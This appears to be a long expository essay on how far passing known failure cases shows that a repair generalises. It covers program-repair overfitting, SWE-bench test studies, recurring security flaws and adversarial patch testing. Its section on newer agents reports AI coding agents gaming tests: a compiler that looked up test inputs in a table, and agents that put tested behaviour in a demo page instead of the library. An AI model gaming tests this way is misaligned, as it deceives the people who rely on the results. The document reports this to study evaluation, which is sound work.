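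Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once with a warning and once when they thought the stall exercises were over. Half had the warning first and half had the surprise first. With the warning, 16 of the 20 gave priority to pushing the nose down, as the procedure requires, but only 6 did without it. None met more of the four performance criteria when surprised than when warned, though all of them still recovered the aircraft without a dramatic loss of height.

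Landman and colleagues had also distracted the pilots just before the surprise stall by asking them to look away from the displays and rate how sick they felt. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, objects that the distraction could equally explain the poorer responses. But an experiment by Kinney and David O'Hare, which Diarra and colleagues describe, used no such distraction. When an engine failed unexpectedly in the simulator, 45.5% of the pilots crashed or tried to land on water, whereas none crashed when they expected the failure.

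Airlines can't rehearse every possible emergency. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) point out that modern aircraft have too many possible states for "if-then" checklists to cover. They consider such checklists useful but brittle, and recommend training pilots to adapt.

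### Hard examples

Some successes on a single case are more informative than the argument suggests.

**The repairer had never seen the case.** Suppose a repairer meets its first full disk and writes a patch that works. The third premise doesn't apply, because nobody chose or tuned the repairer using this failure. Its first success is a test on a novel mechanism and can multiply the odds that the repairer is general by 9, although repeating the test afterwards adds little evidence of breadth. The first success is weaker evidence if the repairer had many tries. A narrow repairer with a 10% chance per try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. A general repairer with a 90% chance per try is almost certain to succeed, so the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.5. To get the full benefit of a first encounter, an evaluator should allow one submission and judge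 it on inputs that the repairer hasn't seen.

**A proof can show that a fix is correct for all inputs, which repeated trials cannot.** If a programmer proves that extracting an archive never writes outside the target directory, whatever the names of its entries, the proof covers the sibling directory and every other path. The second premise is about trials, so it doesn't apply to proofs. But the programmer may prove the wrong property. In 2016, someone could have validly proved that the plexus-utils check rejected every path that didn't begin with the characters of the target directory's path, and the sibling directory would still have been open to attack. Even a proof of the right property covers only the path flaw, so it is no evidence that the same repairer could fix the XML comments.

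**One genuine recovery rules out total inability.** It can also make general ability more probable, by removing a competing explanation. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 50% chance that the repair does nothing, a 40% chance that it is narrow, and a 10% chance that it is general. A useless repair would pass by luck 2% of the time, and the other two would pass 95% of the time. After one pass, the probability that the repair is general rises from 10% to 19.6%, because the useless repair has been nearly eliminated. After 49 more passes, it is 20.0%. Narrow and general repairs pass equally often, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 1 however many times the test is repeated. Success on a known case can therefore be evidence of general ability, but almost all of that evidence comes from the first pass.

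**One case causes most of the harm.** If one database fault causes 90% of a company's failed orders, the company may not care about general recovery. A patch that works on that fault 95% of the time would save 85.5% of the lost orders, while a general repairer that fixed half of all failures would save 50%. The company should choose the narrow patch and test it on the known case enough times to be confident in the 95% figure. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the company is claiming that the patch reduces harm, not that it can repair many kinds of failure. But once the patch is in place, the database fault will account for less than a third of the orders still being lost, and the company can't learn how to save the rest by testing that fault again.

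## Regression suites: what passing the old failures shows

Programmers rarely test a change on just one known case. A project that has run for years has hundreds, which its programmers keep in a *regression suite*, a fixed set of past failures and successes that they rerun after every change. Because the suite can cover many failure mechanisms, a perfect score on it is stronger evidence for a patch than fifty passes on one case. But the repairer has usually seen the whole suite and kept changing the patch until it passed.

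Regression suites are good at catching two kinds of mistake. A programmer may delete the path check while tidying the plexus-utils code, so that the old attack works again, or may tighten the check so far that it rejects ordinary archives. Rerunning the suite exposes either mistake quickly, even if nobody on the project remembers why the check is there.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

A *fail-to-pass* test fails on the old program and passes on a properly repaired one. A *pass-to-pass* test passes on both. The labels depend on which versions are compared. Of the four tests that came with the 2025 fix to plexus-utils, only the sibling-directory test is fail-to-pass, because the 2016 code already handled the other three. If the fix were compared with the original code, which had no check, the test for climbing to a parent directory would be fail-to-pass too.

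A patch can pass one group of tests without passing the other. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a small trial of the coding agent Claude Code on five SWE-bench tasks. Two of the patches broke nothing but did not make the required change. Another broke five tests that used to pass, and a fourth broke seven. On average, the five patches passed 80% of the hidden tests, although at least four of them had failed their task.

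Pass-to-pass tests can also be wrong, because they record what the program did, which isn't always what it should have done. A correct repair may fail a test whose expected output was copied from the buggy program.

### How a patch comes to fit its tests

A repairer that can see a finite set of tests may fit its patch to those tests alone. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of this.

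A student in an introductory programming class had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers. The student's version worked unless the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. On (2, 0, 1), for instance, it never reached an instruction to return an answer. GenProg received this program and six tests. One of its patches included a new rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first. The only test that meets this condition is (2, 0, 1), where the third number happens to be the median. So the patch passed all six tests, but on (8, 6, 2) it returns 2 instead of 6.

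On seven other tests that GenProg hadn't seen, the student's buggy program passed six and the "repaired" one passed five. With a different random seed, GenProg produced another patch, which returns the third number whenever neither of the other two is the median. That patch is correct for every input. Both patches passed all six visible tests, so those tests couldn't distinguish the correct patch from the faulty one.

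To measure how often this happens, Smith and colleagues collected 998 buggy versions of six homework programs. The instructor's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the text of the assignment, and the tool KLEE generated most of the other from the instructor's solution, choosing inputs that together exercise every branch of the code. The repairer could use one suite to build a patch, which was then tested on the other.

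The main experiments used the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, a tool that tries random single edits, each had 20 attempts at every version, with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's tests. GenProg found a patch for 59.9% of the versions and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. Each patch passed every test the tool had used. When the tools used the full suite, the median patch from either one passed only 75% of the held-out tests.

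Patches built with more of the instructor's tests did better on the held-out ones, though Smith and colleagues note that none of the relationships they found was strong. The type of test mattered more. The results were much worse when patches built with KLEE's tests were evaluated on the instructor's tests. The six tests in the median example came from KLEE. They exercise every branch of the instructor's solution, but three contain repeated numbers, and the set omits several orderings of three different numbers.

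The risk of damage was highest for programs that already passed most of their tests. Both tools were more likely to lower these programs' held-out scores than to raise them, presumably because most of the code already worked and a change could easily break it. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use such tools on working software.

Smith and colleagues also scored the students' own programs and found that people overfit too. The students had seen how many of the instructor's tests they passed, but never the tests themselves, and many of their programs still passed the instructor's suite while failing some of KLEE's tests. The difference in quality between the students' patches and the tools' was not statistically significant, but the students were beginners, so this doesn't show that the tools could match professional programmers.

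Trimming GenProg's patches to the smallest version that still worked didn't improve their held-out scores. Generating several patches for the same bug and taking a vote among their outputs didn't help either, except for a negligible gain when TrpAutoRepair had built its patches with KLEE's tests.

### Real bugs in larger programs

Homework programs are very different from real software, so some of the same researchers repeated the experiment on 357 bugs from five large Java projects. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues tested GenProg, TrpAutoRepair, PAR and a newer tool called SimFix, which borrows similar code from elsewhere in the project. At least one of the four produced a patch for 106 of the bugs. The researchers created the independent tests with a test generator and took the correct answers from the developers' fixed version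 of each program. They built a thorough enough suite for 71 bugs, with a median of 648 tests.

Most patches failed at least one independent test. The share that passed all of them was 46.1% for SimFix, 24.3% for GenProg, 19.5% for TrpAutoRepair and 13.8% for PAR. The average patch passed about 96% of the tests, but the buggy programs had already passed 98.3%. Motwani and colleagues therefore compared each program before and after repair, using the tool's best patch for each bug. Of 137 such patches, 65% did not improve the score and 28.5% lowered it.

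Motwani and colleagues found that suites with higher coverage were associated with slightly worse patches, whereas Smith and colleagues had found the opposite. Smith and colleagues varied the number of tests and treated that as coverage, while Motwani and colleagues measured which lines of code the tests ran and accounted separately for the number of tests. Larger suites still helped a little. Both effects were extremely small, so a suite's coverage is a poor guide to the quality of patches built with it.

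The independent tests are also biased, because a patch fails if it handles an input that the specification doesn't cover differently from the developers' version, even when both ways are equally sensible. Motwani and colleagues concede that their tests may favour patches that behave like the developers'. They also write that the method never labels a correct patch as incorrect, which is true only if no other behaviour is acceptable.

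### Language models and tests they write themselves

Bug reports seldom come with a test, so many repair systems have a language model write one from the report, then use it to choose or improve a patch. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) examined how far such tests can be trusted, using 449 issues from real Python projects. One system wrote the patches and another wrote the tests, both using the same model. If a patch failed its test, the model had up to 15 rounds to revise the patch or the test. The study then checked the patches against the developers' hidden tests and the project's older tests.

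| Model | What the patch had passed | Patches | Failed the other tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Model-written test, before revision | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Model-written test, after revision | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Developers' tests, shown to the model | 223 | 13 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | Model-written test, before revision | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
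| GPT-4o | Model-written test, after revision | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | Developers' tests, shown to the model | 194 | 22 | 11.3% |

One of the issues came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its admin pages displayed stored data such as `{"foo": "bar"}` with single quotation marks, which aren't valid in the common data format JSON. The model-written test checked only this example. The revised patch converted the value to JSON and, if the conversion failed, showed the placeholder for an empty field. It passed the visible test, but the hidden tests included a value that JSON can't represent. Django was supposed to display that value in its ordinary Python form, but the patch would have made the field look empty to an administrator.

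The "before revision" figures measure how often a wrong patch passes a model-written test. This isn't overfitting in the strict sense, because the repairer wrote those patches without seeing the test. The same model wrote both the patch and the test, so both may reflect the same misreading of the issue. Ahmed and colleagues didn't try to separate bad tests from bad patches.

The revision stage is closer to real overfitting. With Claude, 22 patches that had failed the visible test passed it after revision, but 14 of them (63.6%) failed the hidden tests. Some of the 14 would probably have failed anyway, since the first attempts on these issues had already failed. The other eight passed all the tests, but one of them had already passed the hidden tests before revision, and revision broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five.

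Hiding the visible test's code and telling the model only whether its patch passed didn't solve the problem, as 13 of 18 newly passing patches still failed the hidden tests. With further information removed, 8 of 14 failed. These numbers are too small to rank the settings. The rows for the developers' tests are more informative, because they show that some patches passed every test of the requested change but broke something that had worked before, which is what pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch.

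Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are now several generations old, and newer experiments measure related problems but not the same rate. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on writing 30 programs from scratch, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, while the held-out tests combined features. All the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One compiler consisted of 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a table instead of compiling them.

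Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. The compiler is certainly an example. But combining features is harder than building them one at a time, and an agent that honestly tried and failed to combine them would produce the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits either explanation. The largest gaps also tended to occur on larger programs, though only loosely.

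A different problem appears in *Building to the Test* (2026), by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz. They asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other programmers could use in their own web pages. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run 222 tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the tests' code. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222, and in the twelfth the agent never ran the tests. Agents without access to the tests scored between 148 and 189.

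The tests needed a page to click on, so the agents that ran them built a demonstration page. In 7 of the 12 runs, they put some of the tested behaviour directly into that page and left the corresponding part of the library missing or unused. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns in one of these runs, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a run where the page used the library, 12 of the 29 failed. New inputs might not have exposed the problem, because the page did implement the behaviour. An evaluator has to check that the tests exercise what someone asked for.

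These were construction tasks with few runs, so they don't establish how often current agents overfit when they repair bugs. But they show that much newer models can still pass the visible tests without delivering what the tests were meant to check.

### Does overfitting have to happen?

Al-Bataineh thinks some overfitting is unavoidable, however good the tests become. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) presents the argument roughly as follows:

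1. A patch is *plausible* if it passes every test in the suite, and *correct* if it meets the specification on every allowed input. An overfitted patch is plausible but wrong on some input outside the suite.
2. Correctness is a property of what a program does. Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can decide such a property for all possible programs, unless every program has the property or none does.
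3. So no procedure can take any patched program whatever and always determine whether it is correct. That applies to test suites, code analysers and trained classifiers alike.
4. Every general method of checking patches is therefore incomplete, and overfitted patches can get through.

One of Al-Bataineh's examples is a program that halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until the number reaches 1. The program passes its tests, but an automatic prover returned "unknown" when used to check whether the loop always ends.

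The theorem is sound, but it explains less of the overfitting described above than the argument implies. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but someone judging a repair needs an answer about only one patch and can often get it. Al-Bataineh accepts that correctness is decidable for programs without loops and for programs with a finite set of inputs. The median function meets both conditions. GenProg's two patches choose an answer only by comparing the three numbers, which can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties. Thirteen tests, one for each ordering, would be enough to show whether either patch is correct, but the bad patch got through because GenProg had only six.

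A missing specification is a separate problem from the limit set by Rice's theorem. Even a perfect verifier couldn't check the Django patch until someone decided what the page should display when a value isn't valid JSON. But fuller specifications don't guarantee good repairs. Motwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which repairers had hand-written contracts to follow, which specify more than tests do, and still produced correct patches for only 59% of the bugs.

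Al-Bataineh proposes that researchers report, alongside each pass rate, how much of the input domain remains unverified, but doesn't claim that overfitting can't be reduced. Counting untested inputs alone would be misleading. With 32-bit integers, the median function has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs, so 13 tests would leave practically all of them untried, even though those tests settle the question. An evaluator needs a reason to think that one input represents many others, and can then use it to choose tests.

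### What better tests catch, and what they wrongly reject

Better tests can catch many wrong patches that existing suites accept. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues improved the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. First, they looked for code that each fix affected but the existing tests never ran, and had a language model write tests for it. Then they had a model write deliberately flawed patches that passed all the existing tests, and wrote new tests to reject them.

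The improved tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on the benchmark's public ranking that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, agents had to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. Twenty-five patches passed the original test, which used a text password, but would have failed on a password stored as a number.

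The agents weren't supposed to see the original tests either, so fitting a visible suite doesn't fully explain this. Hiding tests stops a repairer from building a patch around them, but hidden tests can still be too weak to catch a wrong patch.

Tests can also check different requirements. *SWE-Gate* (2026) added tests for the kinds of constraint that reviewers impose on a code change, and told the agents the constraints. Of 644 patches that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34.3%) failed the new ones. Of GPT-5.5's 227 working patches, 160 also met the constraints. A patch can fix the bug and still break a rule that reviewers care about, so failing the new tests doesn't mean that the bug remains.

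Automatically generated tests are better at preventing some kinds of overfitting than others. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) distinguishes patches that fix only part of the bug from patches that break something else. In an evaluation on 224 Java bugs, generated tests helped with the second problem. That makes sense because a tool can record the old program's outputs on thousands of inputs, and most of them will be right. The old program's outputs are wrong for the inputs that trigger the bug, so the tool can't use them to test whether a patch fixes it fully.

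Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models compare each task's description with its tests. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 35% in a harder benchmark called SWE-bench Pro, because the tests required details that the description never mentioned. When Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests for the flagged tasks in Verified, 61% of 2,186 failed patches passed. Counting those patches as successes would raise some agents' scores by as much as 12 percentage points.

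So the same benchmark accepts some wrong patches and rejects some right ones. The two corrections can't simply be added, because some patches that pass the relaxed tests may still be wrong, and some that *SWE-ABS* rejects may be valid alternatives, although Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that depended on details of the developers' fix. A failure on a hidden test is therefore evidence of overfitting only if the test checks something that the repairer was given or could have inferred.

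Tests written by current models accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran agent-written tests against 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, using the benchmarks' official tests to decide which patches were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.12% of the wrong patches and accepted 76.47% of the correct ones. At these rates, if a repairer produced 50 correct patches and 50 wrong ones, the GPT tests would accept about 25 correct patches and 6 wrong ones, and the Claude tests about 38 and 13. Someone who will release patches without further review may prefer the stricter GPT tests, while someone who plans to read the patches anyway may prefer the Claude tests because they keep more of the correct ones.

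Software for detecting overfitted patches involves the same trade-off. Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, found that other detectors reduced the number of bugs fixed because they discarded correct patches. Their own detector removed more of the wrong patches while keeping the same share of correct ones.

Lu and colleagues counted a set of tests as fully reliable on a task if it detected the original bug, accepted the developers' fix and every other correct patch, and rejected every wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, meeting this standard on only 9.21% of the tasks. Some of the shortfall reflects disagreements with the official tests over behavior that the issue doesn't specify. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so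 it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch that they accept. The issue mentions neither point, so anyone writing a test from it has to guess what Caddy's maintainers want.

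## Same-mechanism suites: new cases of a known failure mechanism

A regression test can keep passing after the flaw behind it has come back. In 2013, the developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in the code that records which pages a user has visited. The code used memory after releasing it, a mistake that attackers can often exploit to take control of the browser. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero security team, reports that the developers closed every route to the flaw, including one that nobody had reported, and added a test. In December 2016, a code clean-up affecting 95 files undid part of the fix. Attackers eventually found the flaw, and Apple fixed it again in January 2022.

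When Stone ran the 2013 test on the vulnerable version of WebKit, it didn't crash. The test followed the code path in the original report, which another safeguard from 2013 still blocked. The flaw had returned on a different path, through code that scrolls to a new position when a user goes back within a page. To find a way to reach that code, Stone altered WebKit so that any test reaching it would fail, then ran the 80 tests of the history feature and found that only five did.

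The old and new attacks have the same mechanism because in both, the browser loses count of what is still using the memory. A same-mechanism suite is a held-out collection of new cases that share a known failure mechanism. To build one, an evaluator first has to decide which failures have the same mechanism.

### Deciding what counts as the same mechanism

Symptoms don't reliably show whether two failures share a mechanism. A language model that states a falsehood may be giving in to pressure from a user or following an instruction to lie. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, treat these as two mechanisms, because training that stops one need not stop the other. Failures can also share a mechanism and look different. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, describes a flaw in Chrome's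 JavaScript engine that a single line of code triggers with no visible effect, but that attackers used to build a working exploit.

How broadly we label the mechanism also affects which cases count as the same. Between December 2018 and January 2020, one group of attackers exploited four flaws in JScript, an old scripting engine in Internet Explorer. Each time, the engine's garbage collector, which frees memory a program no longer needs, failed to track a variable that was still in use. The label "memory corruption" would also cover most of the other flaws that attackers were exploiting in 2020, while "the collector ignores the list of arguments while sorting an array" would exclude a later attack that used named arguments instead of the list.

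A workable rule is that two failures share a mechanism if one intervention would remove both while preserving the behaviour that people want. For the four JScript flaws, that intervention would be making the garbage collector track every variable still in use. Without the requirement to preserve wanted behaviour, deleting JScript would also qualify, and the rule would group the four flaws with every unrelated flaw in it.

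The rule has at least three weaknesses. One is that a failure may have several correct fixes, only some of which remove the other failure. Stone explains in detail an example from FreeType, a library for drawing fonts. In 2014, a researcher found that a large image embedded in a font could make FreeType set aside too little memory, because the calculated size was too big for its variable and wrapped round to a small number. The developers added a check that rejected images more than 32,767 pixels wide or high.

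In 2020, attackers exploited the same function through a different arithmetic error. FreeType shortened the width and height from 32 bits to 16 before checking them, so a width of 65,537 became 1 and passed the check. FreeType then allocated enough memory for one pixel per row, but the code that filled the memory still used the full width. Checking the original width and height would have stopped both attacks, so the rule puts them in the same group. But a programmer could have corrected the 2014 calculation by using a larger variable, and could fairly object to losing marks because the 2020 attack still worked.

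The rule can also separate failures that seem to belong together. Apple's and Microsoft's font software both descend from the same Adobe code, but they split from it more than 20 years ago. In 2014, someone reported that Microsoft's version mishandled a negative number of arguments. Six years later, attackers exploited the same flaw in a different command in Apple's version. No single patch could have fixed both, because the two companies maintain separate code. For the rule to group these failures, an intervention has to mean something like "reject negative counts" rather than an edit to a particular file. That brings back the problem of breadth, because "reject bad input" would again cover almost everything.

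The rule is weakest for trained models, because one training run can make many changes at once. Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train two large models to behave better on ten measures, including deception, harassment and encouraging emotional reliance, and the agents found methods that improved the measures jointly. Taken literally, the rule would treat all ten as a single mechanism. An evaluator who applies it to a model therefore needs to write down the suspected cause and the kind of intervention in advance. Labelling is still difficult after that. When two AI annotators labelled agents' failures for a benchmark called BenchTrace, their agreement scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, depending on the task.

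For security patches, Iranmanesh and colleagues devised a version of the rule that a computer can check. An exploit enters their main test suite only if it works on the original program and the developers' official fix blocks it. A single intervention, the official fix, therefore removes both the reported attack and the new one. This check would exclude the sibling-directory attack on plexus-utils, because the official fix of 2016 did not block it. They therefore keep a second suite of exploits that work both before and after the official fix, and use human judgement to decide whether those exploits belong to the same weakness.

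### How often attackers return to a known flaw

Attackers have a strong incentive to find new cases of old flaws, so their successes are useful evidence about patches. They particularly value *zero-days*, flaws they can exploit before the vendor has released a fix. Stone found that 6 of the 24 zero-days investigators caught in use during 2020 were closely related to already public flaws.

Some of the changes were tiny. One attack on Windows sent a message to the program that handles printing for older applications and made it copy data to an address the attacker chose. An attack from the previous year had done the same thing with a different type of message. Microsoft's first patch for the newer attack changed how the message specified addresses but still didn't restrict where the data could go. A fuller fix in January 2021 required every copy to stay inside the message's own memory.

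Google's patch for the Chrome flaw wrongly assumed that a loop counter changes by the same amount on every pass, so an attacker could bypass it by changing the amount partway through. A second patch closed that gap but introduced another security flaw. Microsoft's patch for one of the JScript flaws would have failed even a test on the known case, because the original exploit still worked.

Stone calls a patch *correct* if it completely stops exploitation of a flaw, and *comprehensive* if it also applies the fix everywhere it is needed. A suite can test whether a patch is correct with variations on the reported attack, and whether it is comprehensive with attacks on other parts of the program that contain the same mistake.

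The share of zero-days related to earlier flaws was higher in the first half of 2022. By 15 June, investigators had disclosed 18, and Stone (2022) classified at least nine of them as variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four were variants of zero-days from the year before. An iPhone flaw remained because the earlier patch checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. In at least two of the nine cases, one of them in WebKit, the vendor had fixed the flaw and later undone the fix. These two cases show the value of testing an old mechanism by more than one route, but they don't show that the first patch was too narrow.

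These percentages are shares of detected attacks, so they don't measure what share of patches are incomplete. Many patches may have left nothing for attackers to find, and investigators may be better at recognising attacks that resemble ones they know. The 2020 figure also depends on some difficult classifications. Stone counts the Apple font flaw despite doubting that Apple could have been expected to learn of it from Microsoft's patch, and a Firefox flaw despite doubting that anyone exploited it. Treating the Apple flaw as unrelated and removing the Firefox flaw would still leave 4 of 23 detected zero-days, or 17%, as close relatives of public flaws.

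### Changing the details

The easiest way to produce new cases is to automatically change superficial details of a known one. A *fuzzer* makes random changes to an input and runs the program on each version. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) started a fuzzer from the crashing input for each of 178 flaws in C and C++ programs and ran it for 12 hours. They used the results to test patches from their own repair agent, Kumushi, and from OpenAI's Codex, both using GPT-5.2.

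Codex wrote 174 patches that stopped the original crash and passed the project's tests. Of these, 21 failed on at least one of the fuzzer's variations of the input. Kumushi wrote 175 such patches, and 23 failed. So even simple changes to the input expose some narrow patches.

Many other bad patches apparently got past the fuzzer. Three graduate students with experience in vulnerability research examined each surviving patch without knowing which agent had written it. By majority vote, they judged that 34 of Codex's 153 surviving patches and 23 of Kumushi's 152 stopped the crash without fixing its cause. If they were right, the fuzzer missed more bad Codex patches than it caught. Their judgement doesn't prove that these patches can be exploited, since a patch that treats only a symptom may still block every practical exploit. Wang and colleagues also used the same kind of fuzzing to help Kumushi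 locate the faulty code, so the variations were a less independent test for Kumushi than for Codex.

An evaluator can vary questions as well as crashing inputs. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it must also answer four close variants of each question correctly to get credit, its score falls to 86%.

The drop could occur because small changes confuse the model or simply because the model has to succeed repeatedly. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get five in a row right only 86% of the time, even if the variants were no harder than the original. A control with the same number of attempts at the unchanged question is needed to distinguish the two explanations. Tests of repaired agents need a similar control, because an agent that fails on a new case might also have failed on another run of the known case.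 Still, the stricter score, which requires success on every variant, is a better model of security, because an attacker needs only one variant to work.

### Moving further from the known case

The number of new cases matters less if they are all close to the original failure. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) controls how close the new case is when testing agents that learn from failure by storing lessons or rewriting their own instructions. The agent first sees a recorded failure, such as walking back and forth between the same two locations in a text adventure. It then enters a situation where it could make the same kind of mistake. That situation comes from the same recorded run, a different run of the same subtask, or a different subtask.

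The test starts from a recorded run, just before the mistake, so the agent can't miss the situation by taking a different route. Huang and colleagues can also insert up to nine recordings of unrelated failures between the lesson and the test, to see whether the agent forgets.

On Jericho, a set of text adventures, agents using the Qwen3-32B model scored lower on tests further from the original failure. When the test came from a different subtask and directly followed the lesson, all six learning methods scored below an agent that learned nothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overly specific lessons that the agents applied too rigidly. So a repair that fails to generalise may also make an agent perform worse on new cases.

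Across all the Jericho tests, the agent that learned nothing avoided the target failure 30.1% of the time, and the best learning method avoided it 43.1% of the time. The 13-point difference is a fairer measure of learning than the 43.1%.

A correct diagnosis seemed to help agents avoid new cases of a mistake. For single-step mistakes, agents avoided the new case 48.5% of the time when the underlying model could detect, locate and explain the old mistake, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. Agents whose models correctly located the mistake, whether or not they could explain it, did slightly worse than the rest. The link between full diagnosis and avoidance is only a correlation, and easier failures may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid. But it fits the working rule for mechanisms that someone who knows where a failure happened but not why has little basis for choosing an intervention that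 covers other cases.

### Attacking the finished patch

A fixed suite may miss the particular gap that a patch leaves open. An evaluator can instead have an adversary study the patch and look for a way round it. P2Patch, the repair system that Iranmanesh and colleagues introduced in October 2026, builds this into the repair process:

1. One AI agent, the attacker, receives a description of the weakness and writes an exploit that works on the original program.
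2. A second agent changes the program until the exploit fails.
3. The attacker examines the patched program and looks for a different exploit of the same weakness.
4. If it finds one, the second agent has to block that exploit as well, without letting the first one back in. The attacker then tries again, for up to four rounds.

A separate program, rather than the agents themselves, determines whether they have succeeded by running each exploit and recording it as working, blocked or inconclusive. The inconclusive category prevents a broken test from counting as a successful repair. P2Patch also prevents the attacker from weakening the program and the repairer from tampering with the exploits. After the last round, the patch must block every exploit the attacker found, cause no new test failures, and pass a human review.

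Iranmanesh and colleagues tried P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. In 41 runs (41%), the attacker found new working exploits after the patch had blocked the first one, for a total of 68 new exploits. The attacker's success rate didn't obviously fall in later rounds, though few runs got that far. In four runs, it was still finding new exploits when it reached the limit. With three other models, the share of runs with a new exploit ranged from 31% to 47%.

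The 41% is an upper bound on how often the attacker found a genuinely different exploit. P2Patch calls for a distinct exploit, but automatically checks only that it works and doesn't repeat an earlier command, so a new exploit may be an old one in another encoding. The procedure also runs each new exploit only on the patched program, so in principle the exploit could depend on a mistake that the patch introduced.

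The exploits that the attacker finds can't measure the quality of the final patch, because the repairer has seen them all and used them to build it. For evaluation, people wrote a separate set of exploits and finalised it before scoring. The agents couldn't see these exploits, the official fix or the vulnerability's catalogue number, and they couldn't search the web. The evaluators ran the held-out exploits only on the finished patch. The models may still have learned about some of these public vulnerabilities in training, which could raise every method's score.

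The official fixes block 324 of the held-out exploits, including at least one for each vulnerability, and miss 66, which are spread over 40 vulnerabilities. The table gives the average share of held-out exploits that each method blocked per vulnerability, with a score of zero where the method produced no acceptable patch.

| What guided the repair | Exploits the official fix blocks | Exploits the official fix misses |
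|---|---|---|
| A description of the weakness | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| The description and one working exploit | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| The same, plus attacks on each patch | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Giving the repairer one working exploit had no statistically detectable effect. Attacking the patches did have a detectable effect, and it never lowered a vulnerability's score. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. The gains were concentrated in a few vulnerabilities. On exploits that the official fix blocks, the full system and the simplest one scored the same for 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities.

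Showing the repairer a working exploit can make its repair narrower. For a path flaw in the Java library hutool, the repairer that saw only the description blocked four of five held-out exploits, while the one that saw a working exploit concentrated on that route and blocked only one. The attacker then failed to find another exploit that worked against the narrower patch, so P2Patch accepted it. An unsuccessful attack is weak evidence that a repair is complete, unless there is reason to think the attacker would have found a gap.

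The full system cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the simplest repairer. Iranmanesh and colleagues didn't report what the simplest repairer would achieve with the same budget, so the comparison doesn't show that attacking patches is the best use of the extra money. But the new exploits give the repairer a good way to choose among its patches, which extra attempts alone would not.

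Of the 98 final patches that P2Patch accepted, 22 still allowed at least one held-out exploit that the official fix blocks. Patches from other systems did much worse. LoopRepair, an earlier system that checks its patches against a single crashing input, accepted its own patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. Its patches blocked every held-out exploit for only 10 of the 39 vulnerabilities on which they could be scored.

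There is some evidence that the exploits written for the second suite expose defects real developers care about, rather than artificial ones. Developers closed 14 of the gaps that official fixes had left, typically about two years after those fixes, and in 12 of these cases their records describe the same defect. Iranmanesh and colleagues reported to the projects concerned nine other gaps that were still open, but note that attackers may not be able to reach some of them in practice.

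### The same failure in another domain or format

For a language model, a new case may involve a different subject or a different kind of task. Chen and colleagues used such changes to test repairs to ten alignment failures, cases where a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. AI agents, called automated alignment researchers in the study, developed the repairs. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small model, and had about 30 minutes of computing time on one chip to try it. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

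For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. They could see the scores but not the test questions. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training closed, then combined these fractions with a geometric mean. If any benchmark failed to improve, the combined score was zero, so an agent couldn't get a high score by improving only one.

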